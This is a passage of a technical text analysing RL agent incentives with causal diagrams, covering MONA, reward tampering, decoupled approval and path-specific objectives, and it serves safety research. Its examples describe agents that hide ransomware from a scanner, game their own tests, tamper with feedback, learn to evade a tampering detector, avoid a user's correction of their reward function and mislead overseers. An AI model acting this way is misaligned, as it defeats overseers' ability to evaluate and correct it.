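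These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent more careful, but they don't show whether the diagrams are accurate. The software checks each diagram for loops, disconnected parts and other structural faults, so it would pass a diagram that had none of these faults but left out the agent's effect on its own reward.

Other researchers have used language models to build causal graphs without decisions or utilities. The system in *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model for short statements that one thing causes another and assembles them into a graph. The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) presents two variables and offers four answers: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, neither causes the other, or "don't know". The method treats these answers as noisy.

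For the path test, a wrong "neither" is the most harmful answer because it can remove the only path through a variable and make an incentive seem impossible. A wrongly added arrow only gives the designer one more path to investigate. Using a language model to suggest arrows that a human modeller has missed would therefore be safer than using it to rule arrows out.

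## Ordinary and myopic objectives compared

An action can affect rewards for many steps afterwards, and the designer of a reinforcement learning (RL) system decides how many of those rewards count when training that action. Farquhar and colleagues propose counting very few, to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from a strategy that its designers don't want and that needs at least two steps to work. A single-step hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself, such as a chatbot reply that flatters the user's beliefs.

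They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, because an early action can corrupt the evaluation of a later one and a long plan can lead to situations no human has seen. In one of their examples, an agent trained to make money with a computer starts sending ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the designers penalise whatever the scanner finds, training on the full return may teach the agent to compress the code first so the scanner misses it.

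In a post about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways training can make an agent take the future into account. The usual way, which they call foresight via optimisation, trains each action on the rewards that actually follow it. The agent then learns whatever leads to high reward, whether or not anyone understands why. In the alternative, foresight via reward, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be later and rewards it immediately. MONA uses only foresight via reward.

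### Four objectives for the same action

As before, action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i$, which yields reward $r_i$, and the last step is $T$. MONA divides the reward into an immediate part from the environment, $r_i^I$, and the overseer's approval, $r_i^A$. Given the previous state, training can choose $a_i$ to maximise the expected value of any of these totals:

$$\text{Full return:}\quad \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

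$$\text{Immediate reward only:}\quad r_i$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r_i^I + r_i^A$$

$$M\text{-step myopia:}\quad \sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j^I \;+\; r_{i+M-1}^A$$

The second is the first with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to zero. The fourth counts $M$ immediate rewards and then one approval for everything after them, so $M = 1$ gives MONA. (The formula that Farquhar and colleagues print counts $M+1$ rewards and puts the approval one step later, but elsewhere they treat MONA as a horizon of one, which is the convention used here.)

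The terms in each total are the utility nodes in the diagram for $a_i$. The path criterion then gives the variables on which the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

| Objective | Utility nodes for $a_i$ | Variables with an admitted ICI |
|---|---|---|
| Full return | $r_i, \dots, r_T$ | All states and rewards from step $i$ on, and all later actions |
| Immediate reward only | $r_i$ | $s_i$ and $r_i$ |
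| MONA | $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ | $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ |
| $M$-step myopia | $r_i^I, \dots, r_{i+M-1}^I$ and $r_{i+M-1}^A$ | The utility nodes, the states $s_i, \dots, s_{i+M-1}$, and the actions $a_{i+1}, \dots, a_{i+M-1}$ |

The redesigned recommender, which maximises predicted clicks, also fits this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. The predicted clicks serve as the approval and are the only utility.

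MONA combines two independent design choices. The feedback comes from an overseer's judgement of each step rather than from the eventual outcome, and the feedback on each step trains only that step's action. Some work on *process supervision*, where a model gets feedback on each step of its reasoning, makes only the first choice and still trains early steps on later rewards. In the diagram, the first choice determines the arrows into a reward node, and the second determines which reward nodes count as utilities for $a_i$.

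The combination was described before it was named. The post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* discusses Holden Karnofsky's description of the same idea, which Karnofsky credited mainly to Paul Christiano.

### The theorem and its proof

According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, an ordinary RL agent choosing $a_i$ has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. Under MONA, by the same theorem, the only control incentives are on the present state $s_i$ and the two parts of its reward, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. There is none on any later state or reward.

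The proof looks for paths from $a_i$ to a utility node. With ordinary RL, a path runs through every later state to its reward, as the previous section showed. With MONA, there are two short paths:

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I, \qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A.$$

By Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues, these allow an ICI on $s_i$ and on both parts of the present reward. The action still affects $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it, so the first half of a path to utility exists for later variables too. The second half is missing. Later rewards are not utility nodes for $a_i$, and no arrow runs from a later state or reward back to $r_i^I$ or $r_i^A$. Theorem 18 therefore rules out an ICI on any of them. (The printed proof ends with the condition $j > M$, which should be $j > i$, since $M$ plays no part in the theorem.)

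The same argument applies to later actions, although the theorem doesn't mention them. Under MONA, unlike under ordinary RL, later actions are not on any path to the utility of the present action.

The theorem's wording that an agent "has" an incentive is too strong, since the paths again show only that the diagram admits one. But a MONA agent has no ICI on later variables in any model that fits the diagram, whatever the probabilities and whatever policy the modeller assumes for the other steps. By contrast, the ordinary RL agent's incentive to change opinions in the two-day recommender depended on what it would show on the second day.

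Farquhar and colleagues write informally that an agent has an incentive to control a variable if controlling it directly would bring more utility. This describes value of control, not an ICI. Under MONA, the diagram admits neither for later states, but it admits value of control without an ICI for the previous state, $s_{i-1}$.

### Easy tests or thorough ones

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference in behaviour. It simplifies a task that Farquhar and colleagues gave to a language model. The agent first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which the system grades with those tests. The agent can therefore make its later work easier by writing undemanding tests.

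Let $a_1$ be the choice between easy and thorough tests. The reward $r_1$ is a rater's score for the tests, and $r_2$ is the code's score on them. Easy tests get 0.9 from the rater, and the code scores 1.0 on them. Thorough tests get 1.0 from the rater, but the code scores only 0.7 because it has to handle more cases. There is no discounting.

Ordinary RL trains the first action on both rewards. Easy tests earn $0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9$ and thorough ones $1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7$, so the agent writes easy tests. MONA trains the first action on $r_1$ alone, which is 1.0 for thorough tests and 0.9 for easy ones, so the agent writes thorough tests. Both agents receive the same feedback at the same times, and they differ only in whether the reward for the code counts towards the choice of tests.

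To check for an ICI on the later reward, we set $X = r_2$ and compute the nested counterfactual. The ordinary agent has written easy tests, so we leave the tests easy and change the code score to 0.7, the value it would have had after thorough tests. Utility falls from 1.9 to $0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6$, so there is an ICI on $r_2$. The MONA agent has written thorough tests, and its code will score 0.7. If we change that score to 1.0, the value it would have had after easy tests, the utility of the first action stays at 1.0.

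| | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of easy tests | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Utility of thorough tests | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Best choice | Easy | Thorough |
| Code score after the best choice | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Code score after the other choice | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Utility with the code score reset | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| ICI on the code score? | Yes | No |

Both agents have an instrumental control incentive on the tests, which are part of $s_1$. Replacing the ordinary agent's easy tests with thorough ones would lower its utility from 1.9 to 1.7, while replacing the MONA agent's thorough tests with easy ones would lower its utility from 1.0 to 0.9. The designers want the MONA agent's incentive, because that agent can raise its score only by writing tests that the rater prefers.

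Farquhar and colleagues treat the rater's score as approval here because good tests are useful only for the code that comes later. If the system rewarded only the finished code, an agent trained on immediate reward alone would get 0 for any tests it wrote, so it would have no reason to prefer either kind of test.

MONA leads to thorough tests only because the rater prefers them. In the real task, the rater checks whether each test is valid and correct but not whether the tests cover the whole problem, so it might give both easy and thorough tests 1.0. Training would then push the agent neither towards easy tests nor away from them. If thorough tests contained more mistakes and scored 0.8, MONA would favour the easy ones. The code score would rise to 1.0 as a side effect, although there would still be no ICI on it.

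### What the agent can gain within a step

Under MONA, incentives remain on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. In the tests example, the agent might add a comment claiming that its five simple tests cover every case. Asking the agent to explain each action before the overseer judges it may make the judgement better informed, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead.

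The agent can also hack the second step of the task alone, by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This needs no preparation in the first step, so MONA does not discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is still progress, because a single action is easier to evaluate and usually has less impact.

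That argument depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the designers let the agent submit its tests and code together and give it the sum of the two scores. The multi-step hack then becomes a single-step one, and the diagram no longer has a later reward to protect from the agent's influence. An agent trained with MONA would write easy tests, because they bring a total of 1.9 rather than 1.7.

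Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm in it. Many settings have a natural unit for a step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. The researchers think steps might have to be very small for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small.

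The overseer can safely look at the immediate result of an action, because $s_i$ is already on a path to utility. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, recommends this in the comments under the post by Farquhar and colleagues. In his example, an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, and an inattentive overseer approves. The overseer would see the mistake at the next step and approve of going back, so the agent might be somewhat inefficient but not useless. An overseer who sees the page a click opens could avoid even the first error.

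Another comment compares MONA to economic models in which each generation maximises only its own utility. Such generations may try to bind their successors, or may get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma with them. One of the researchers replied that they hoped for little conflict between an agent's successive steps, since the overseer is supposed to reward progress on long-term plans, but that a bad enough overseer could cause such conflict.

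### Ways to build approval

The theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later events to the approval. An overseer who waits to find out how an action turned out, and only then approves or disapproves, adds such an arrow. The diagram then contains a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to r_i^A,$$

and so admits an ICI on later states, even though training still counts only the reward for step $i$. In the tests example, suppose the overseer waits for the code score and adds it to the approval for the tests. Easy tests again earn 1.9 and thorough ones 1.7.

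Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Method | How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicted outcome, overseer's policy | Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| 2. Predicted value of the action | Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
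| 3. Stronger predictor | Delegates the prediction, for instance to a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| 4. Simulated outcome, overseer's policy | Finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
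| 5. Simulated outcome, agent's policy | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary RL |
| 6. Real outcome | Lets the agent finish the real task and calculates the return | Identical to ordinary RL |

The first method is very restrictive because the overseer has to know how to complete the task. The second requires the overseer to judge a plan, which is often easier than devising one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they use this kind of approval in their main experiments.

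Simulation needs more care in the diagram. The simulated states are separate variables, which we can write as $\hat s_{i+1}, \hat s_{i+2}$ and so on. They give a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to \hat s_{i+1} \to \dots \to r_i^A.$$

If the simulation stays separate from the real task, this path allows an instrumental control incentive on the simulated future but not on the real one. This separation gives little protection if the simulator is accurate, because an action that leads to a hack in the simulation will usually lead to the same hack in reality. If the simulator is less accurate, the agent at least gains nothing from real-world features missing from the simulator.

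Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to the fourth method in a task where an agent rewrites a loan application and then decides on it. They based the approval for each rewrite on the decision made by a frozen model (one that training did not change) after reading the rewrite. This removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but it can still coordinate with the frozen model. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

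The third method, a prediction market, is harder to classify. The post by Farquhar and colleagues lists it among the acceptable sources of approval because traders make their forecasts before the outcome is known. No arrow therefore runs from later states to the approval, so the path criterion rules out an ICI on those states. But a commenter objected that traders might correctly guess that an action will lead to a high reward without understanding why, or without caring whether the designers would like the reason. The reply conceded that, with a market, it is no longer accurate to claim that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

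The click predictor trained on real clicks had the same problem. The arrows show whether approval depends on what happens later in this episode, but not whether the approval already includes an accurate predictor's estimate of a hack's value.

In large-scale training, approval would probably have to come from a model rather than from a person at every step. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) builds such a model for a small gridworld where the agent can block a camera to score twice. Heath trains two classifiers on sampled trajectories, one to predict the probability that the agent will behave as intended and the other to predict the probability that it will hack the reward. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

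In a small pilot, the best such model led to no observed hacking, but the intended behaviour occurred only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack, so this design loses part of MONA's appeal.

### What MONA can achieve with good approval

A short-sighted agent is of little use if it can't do tasks that take many steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can do when the approval is informative. Both results concern the original decision process, which has immediate rewards $r^I$ and no approval. For any policy $\pi$, let $v_\pi(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ onwards, ignoring discounting for simplicity.

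The first result, Theorem C.3, concerns ideal approval. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the original process, and let the overseer approve each action by the value of the state it leads to, $r_i^A = v_{\pi^*}(s_i)$. MONA then chooses the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_i^I + v_{\pi^*}(s_i) \mid s_{i-1}, a_i\,\big].$$

MONA maximises the immediate reward plus an approval term, which here equals the best return available afterwards. An agent that maximises this sum in every state follows an optimal policy, by the Bellman optimality condition. So MONA gets the highest possible return although it looks only one step ahead, because the approval already accounts for later rewards.

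The theorem is an existence result, and "optimal" refers to the reward as the designers wrote it. If that reward has a flaw, the optimal policy exploits it. In the tests example, if the immediate reward is the rater's score and the approval is the best available code score, the ideal approval is 1.0 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones. Adding the immediate reward gives totals of 1.9 and 1.7, so an agent trained with MONA writes easy tests, just as it would under ordinary RL.

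The diagram still has no path through the later code score, because the approval is calculated in advance from the tests. Similarly, the stored values of the Q-learner in the previous section already included future rewards. MONA therefore protects against a hack only if the overseer's approval differs from the true expected reward by giving the hack no credit. An overseer who based approval solely on perfect predictions of reward would provide no protection.

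The second result, Theorem C.4, uses an expert who need not be optimal. The approval is now $v_\pi(s_i)$, the return the expert would expect after the agent's action. MONA chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q_\pi(s_{i-1}, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_i^I + v_\pi(s_i) \mid s_{i-1}, a_i\,\big].$$

The expert's own action is among the options, so taking MONA's choice once and then following the expert does at least as well as following the expert throughout. Replacing the expert's actions with MONA's choices one step at a time never lowers the expected return, so MONA's policy is a one-step improvement on the expert's and does at least as well from every state. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with imitation, which at best equals the expert.

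This guarantee is also about measured reward. Suppose the expert always writes thorough tests and then honest code, for a total of 1.7. If the expert's honest code would also pass all the easy tests, its expected score after easy tests is 1.0. MONA then gets a higher total than the expert, 1.9, by writing easy tests.

Suppose that full marks on the easy tests require a trick, such as code that always returns the same answer, and that code without the trick would score 0.7 on either set. The expert would not use the trick, so the approval is 0.7 for either set. Under MONA, the total is 1.6 for the easy tests and 1.7 for the thorough tests, so the agent keeps the thorough tests. Approval based on an expert's policy thus blocks hacks whose later steps the expert would not take. It does not block hacks that the expert would complete without noticing, which is the weakness of the fourth method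 in the table.

### Strategies the overseer can't foresee

An overseer who withholds approval from plans they don't understand will also withhold it from good plans they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood how strong it was only after the game. An overseer would have given the move little approval, so MONA would probably not have learned it.

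In Go, giving up surprising strategies would hurt performance with no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designers want and the rules define it precisely. Giving them up makes more sense when the reward is unreliable and a surprising strategy might be either brilliant or a hack. MONA will nearly always score worse on the training reward, because it doesn't maximise the total. To tell whether it is really worse, designers need a better evaluation that they kept out of training.

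But MONA doesn't limit an agent to human performance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent could act faster and on a larger scale than people, or find a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and fix it when it appeared. They wanted to study the method before systems became capable enough to need it.

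### Looking a few steps ahead

$M$-step myopia is a compromise between MONA and ordinary RL. A designer could also shorten an agent's horizon by discounting more heavily, but discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually and never to zero, while an $M$-step objective can give full weight to the next few rewards and none to the rest. In the tests example, a two-step horizon covers the whole task, so the agent writes easy tests again.

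The diagram for a single action admits no ICI beyond the horizon, but training can still connect that action to more distant rewards. With $M = 2$, and leaving approval aside, the first action trains on $r_1 + r_2$ and the second on $r_2 + r_3$. Training may therefore favor a second action that lowers $r_2$ to increase $r_3$. Since the first action trains on $r_2$, the best first action depends on the second action's policy, and so indirectly on $r_3$. The diagram for $a_1$ does not show this dependence because it treats the policy for $a_2$ as given. The effect cannot arise when $M = 1$. Farquhar and colleagues consider it hard to predict but probably more benign than training directly on distant rewards.

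A longer horizon usually brings a higher return and more opportunity for hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path and can't change course afterwards. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100.

| Horizon | Upper path, rewards counted | Lower path, rewards counted | Choice | Total return |
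|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| $M = 2$ | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| $M = 3$ | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead reaches the reward of 100 by luck, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with a loss of 91. Only an agent that plans over the full horizon is guaranteed the best total reward.

Luck of this kind can also lead to a reward hack. If the first step of a long hack happens to look good within the horizon, a short-sighted agent may take it just for that reason and later be close enough to exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but not that it prevents them, even with perfect optimisation. They think such accidents are far less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because strategies that lead to a hidden long-term hack should rarely also look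 best in the short term. How rare the accidents are depends on the overseer. In the tests example, a rater who simply liked short tests would be enough to produce one.

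## Objectives that cut the path without shortening the horizon

MONA takes every later variable off the path to utility, including those the designer would like the agent to plan for. A company might be happy for its recommender to build a loyal audience over several months, but not by changing people's opinions. It could keep the long horizon and cut only the paths that run through opinions. Everitt and colleagues list several methods that remove an instrumental control incentive (ICI) without relying on a short horizon alone, including current-reward-function optimisation, decoupled approval and path-specific objectives. Another proposal, LCDT, changes how the agent makes decisions rather than what it is rewarded for in training.

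### Judging the future by today's reward function

To study agents that can change their own reward function, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, again give that function a node of its own at each step. Let $\Theta_j$ be the reward function in force at step $j$, so that the agent receives $R(s_j; \Theta_j)$. When an ordinary RL agent chooses $a_i$, it maximises the expected value of

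$$\sum_{j=i}^{T} R(s_j; \Theta_j).$$

The diagram contains the path $a_i \to \Theta_i \to r_i$, so it admits an ICI on the reward function.

The running example is a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the rock number starts at $+1$ and the diamond number at $-1$. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has a square that flips its sign when the agent stands there. An ordinary RL agent makes both numbers $+1$ and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

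*Current-reward-function optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, scores all future states with the function in force when the agent chooses:

$$\sum_{j=i}^{T} R(s_j; \Theta_{i-1}).$$

This removes the arrows from later reward functions to the utility of $a_i$. The agent can't influence $\Theta_{i-1}$ either, because it was already in place before the choice.

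A longer path may remain, however. The agent's next action will serve whatever reward function is in force by then, so the first action can affect its own utility through

$$a_1 \to \Theta_1 \to a_2 \to s_2 \to R(s_2; \Theta_0).$$

Everitt and colleagues call this change of goal time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how each treats it. A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later reward function, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it will keep pursuing the current one.

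If there are one diamond and two rocks, and only what ends up in the goal area counts, each agent's expected score for its first move is as follows.

| First move | What the agent later collects | Ordinary RL | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, leave the numbers alone | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Let the user correct the numbers | One diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Make both numbers $+1$ | All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

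The ordinary agent tampers with the numbers. The TI-considering agent does not, but it walks around the user because its current reward function rates a future spent collecting diamonds as a failure. It has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the later reward function, since its score would fall from 2 to −1 if that function changed to the corrected one while the agent still avoided the user. This incentive favors preserving the current reward function, whether the change it prevents is accidental damage to a good function or the correction of a bad one.

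The TI-ignoring agent expects two rocks whatever happens to the numbers, so the diagram for its objective admits no ICI on them. It takes the shortest route, which crosses the user's square, and collects the diamond after the correction. This good result depends partly on the layout. If the shortest route had crossed the square that flips a number, the agent would have had no reason to avoid that square either.

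Everitt and colleagues say the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it. They expect some forms of SARSA to be TI-considering and Q-learning to be TI-ignoring, which fits the earlier finding that Q-learning agents left their off-switch alone.

Ruling out the ICI takes two assumptions, even for a TI-ignoring agent. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the current reward function must depend only on the state of the world, not on later reward functions. For a TI-considering agent to control the reward function only to preserve it, reward functions must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change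 one to learn something from the user's reaction.

A different approach lets the agent plan for corrections without influencing them. The agent predicts which reward function it would have if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and then optimises that function. In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there, so the agent would predict the corrected numbers and collect the diamond. It may still have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is usually welcome but could go as far as forceful interrogation.

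None of these changes stops an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, so the path runs from its action through the camera to the reward. One remedy in the same paper is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what the camera shows, and to have it plan without regard to later changes in how it forms beliefs. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations reveal whether it has done the task.

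### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

An agent may also be able to corrupt feedback within a single step. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, since the path $a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$ from an action to its own approval remains under MONA. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) starts from the same kind of short-sighted training on approval, with a one-step horizon, and adds a separate mechanism to cut this path.

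At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then uses the answer to make $k$ more or less likely. If $a$ corrupts the answer, $a$ gets no credit for it.

Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback given in that step. If the overseer judges the action the agent takes, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose the judged action is decoupled from the action taken, meaning that it is sampled independently, and the policy chooses each action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action, so working scores 6 and tampering scores 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

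The same holds for any corruption that adds an amount $c$ regardless of which action the question was about. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval. *Policy gradient* training changes the policy's parameters in proportion to feedback times the gradient of $\log \pi(k \mid s)$, and the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

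The last term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so on average the agent learns as if nobody had changed the feedback.

If a modeller treats $k$ as the decision, no path runs from it through the state to the feedback. If the decision is instead the whole policy, the path returns, because the policy also chooses $a$. An evolutionary algorithm that kept the policies with the highest recorded feedback would select for tampering even with separate queries. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that their Q-learning version, which uses the same feedback function, can converge to tampering unless it corrects for how often it asks about each action.

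The assumption that tampering affects the feedback on all actions equally is strong, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that it holds in many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own feedback. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is also about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, questions about tampering get $10p$ on average, and questions about working get 1. Training then favours working only if $p$ is below 0.1, so an agent may be safe if it rarely tampers at the start, but not if it explores tampering often.

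The experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback and the agent can push the blocks. The agent's task was to gather small apples and then unlock a door to a large one. The overseer was a network trained on the true rewards, and its feedback included no deliberate penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

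| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

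The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so that is roughly the rate of accidents. Most of the fall from 78% came with the switch to short-sighted approval. The short-sighted agents tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass the blocks, but didn't seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The figures are averages over only two training runs per method, though most results varied little between runs.

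Training an agent against a tampering detector, the more obvious solution, can teach the agent to evade it. The detector was accurate on agents that had not trained against it, but the agent that had learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

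Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder because the action being judged is usually never taken, so the overseer has to imagine its result. Under MONA, the overseer can look at an action's immediate result before judging it. The experiment avoided this difficulty by using a network that could already compute the value of every action.

### Leaving out effects through a delicate variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise these ideas in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage. Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the state and $S$ the rest. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects on the return except those that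 pass through $Z$.

The calculation needs a baseline action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ for the later steps. Up to a constant, the value of a candidate action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the return if the agent takes $a$ but $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar a$. The same kind of nested counterfactual defines an ICI, but here the agent trains on it directly. In the model used to compute the return, no arrow runs into $Z$ from the action or from anything the action affects. By Theorem 18, that model admits no ICI on $Z$, although the action can still affect $Z$ in the real world.

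The choice of baseline matters for the recommender that can't tell its three kinds of user apart. With apolitical posts as the baseline, political posts get 3.2 clicks and apolitical posts get 4, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. With political posts as the baseline, the recommender evaluates every option using the opinions that political posts produce. Political posts then get 5.6 clicks and apolitical posts get 4, so the recommender shows political posts again and changes the same opinions as before, even though it has no ICI on them.

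So a bad baseline can undo the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to take it from a policy that the designers trust. If that policy is too hard to simulate, they suggest using a rule for how $Z$ usually changes on its own, or freezing $Z$ at its present value. The recommender that maximises predicted clicks freezes $Z$, and so does current-reward-function optimisation, which treats the reward function as the delicate variable. They also count decoupled approval as a special case, whose baseline is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

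When an objective covers several steps, experiments alone can't determine its value. Suppose a good post makes a user more loyal, and loyalty leads to more clicks directly but also to more reading, which changes opinions. The designers want to count the direct effect on clicks and leave out the effect through reading. To do this, they have to use the loyalty the candidate post would produce when calculating the direct effect, but the loyalty the baseline post would produce when calculating the effect on reading. No real user can be in both conditions at once, so the designers need a simulator or assumptions about how the two conditions relate.

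In the first of two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. A second agent's objective treats the person's position as the delicate variable and freezes it at "on the path". The short way then appears to be worth nothing, so this agent takes the long way and earns 1. The training reward includes no penalty for pushing someone into the river. If we subtract 11 for doing so, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the second agent still scores 1.

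Farquhar and colleagues then made the second agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and after that it took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. The agent still responds to the actual value of the delicate variable, so it will use a change that it had no incentive to cause.

The second experiment simulated a content recommender with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. The recommenders learned to predict users' interests, and every ten steps the best of them replaced the worst. This selection created an incentive to make users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, and applied the path-specific objective to the score used for selection.

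Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences, with about the same accuracy as before and no appreciable effect on loyalty. They added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they were shown and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. There was some drift even when the recommender chose articles at random.

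Removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable also removes its incentive to protect that variable. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with penalties for affecting the user's preferences. A penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on preferences, so the agent may try to stop someone from developing a new interest. A path-specific objective creates no such incentive, so it also gives the agent no reason to prevent echo chambers. Combining the two would offer some protection but would bring back the incentive to control preferences.

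Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might qualify, since people already face persuasion from many directions, and that an isolated reward function might too. Nobody knows how to prove stability, and their own simulated users don't have it. Real recommenders may well have the same problem, if the posts that best suit someone's current outlook also radicalise them.

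### Ignoring influence on other agents

The methods so far change the training objective, but *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule for the agent's own reasoning. The utility in its diagrams represents what the agent itself wants. The rule builds on causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects. A "lonely" agent first edits its causal model by deleting the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. The agent assumes that other agents act on some fixed expectation of what it will do, and then chooses the best action in the edited model.

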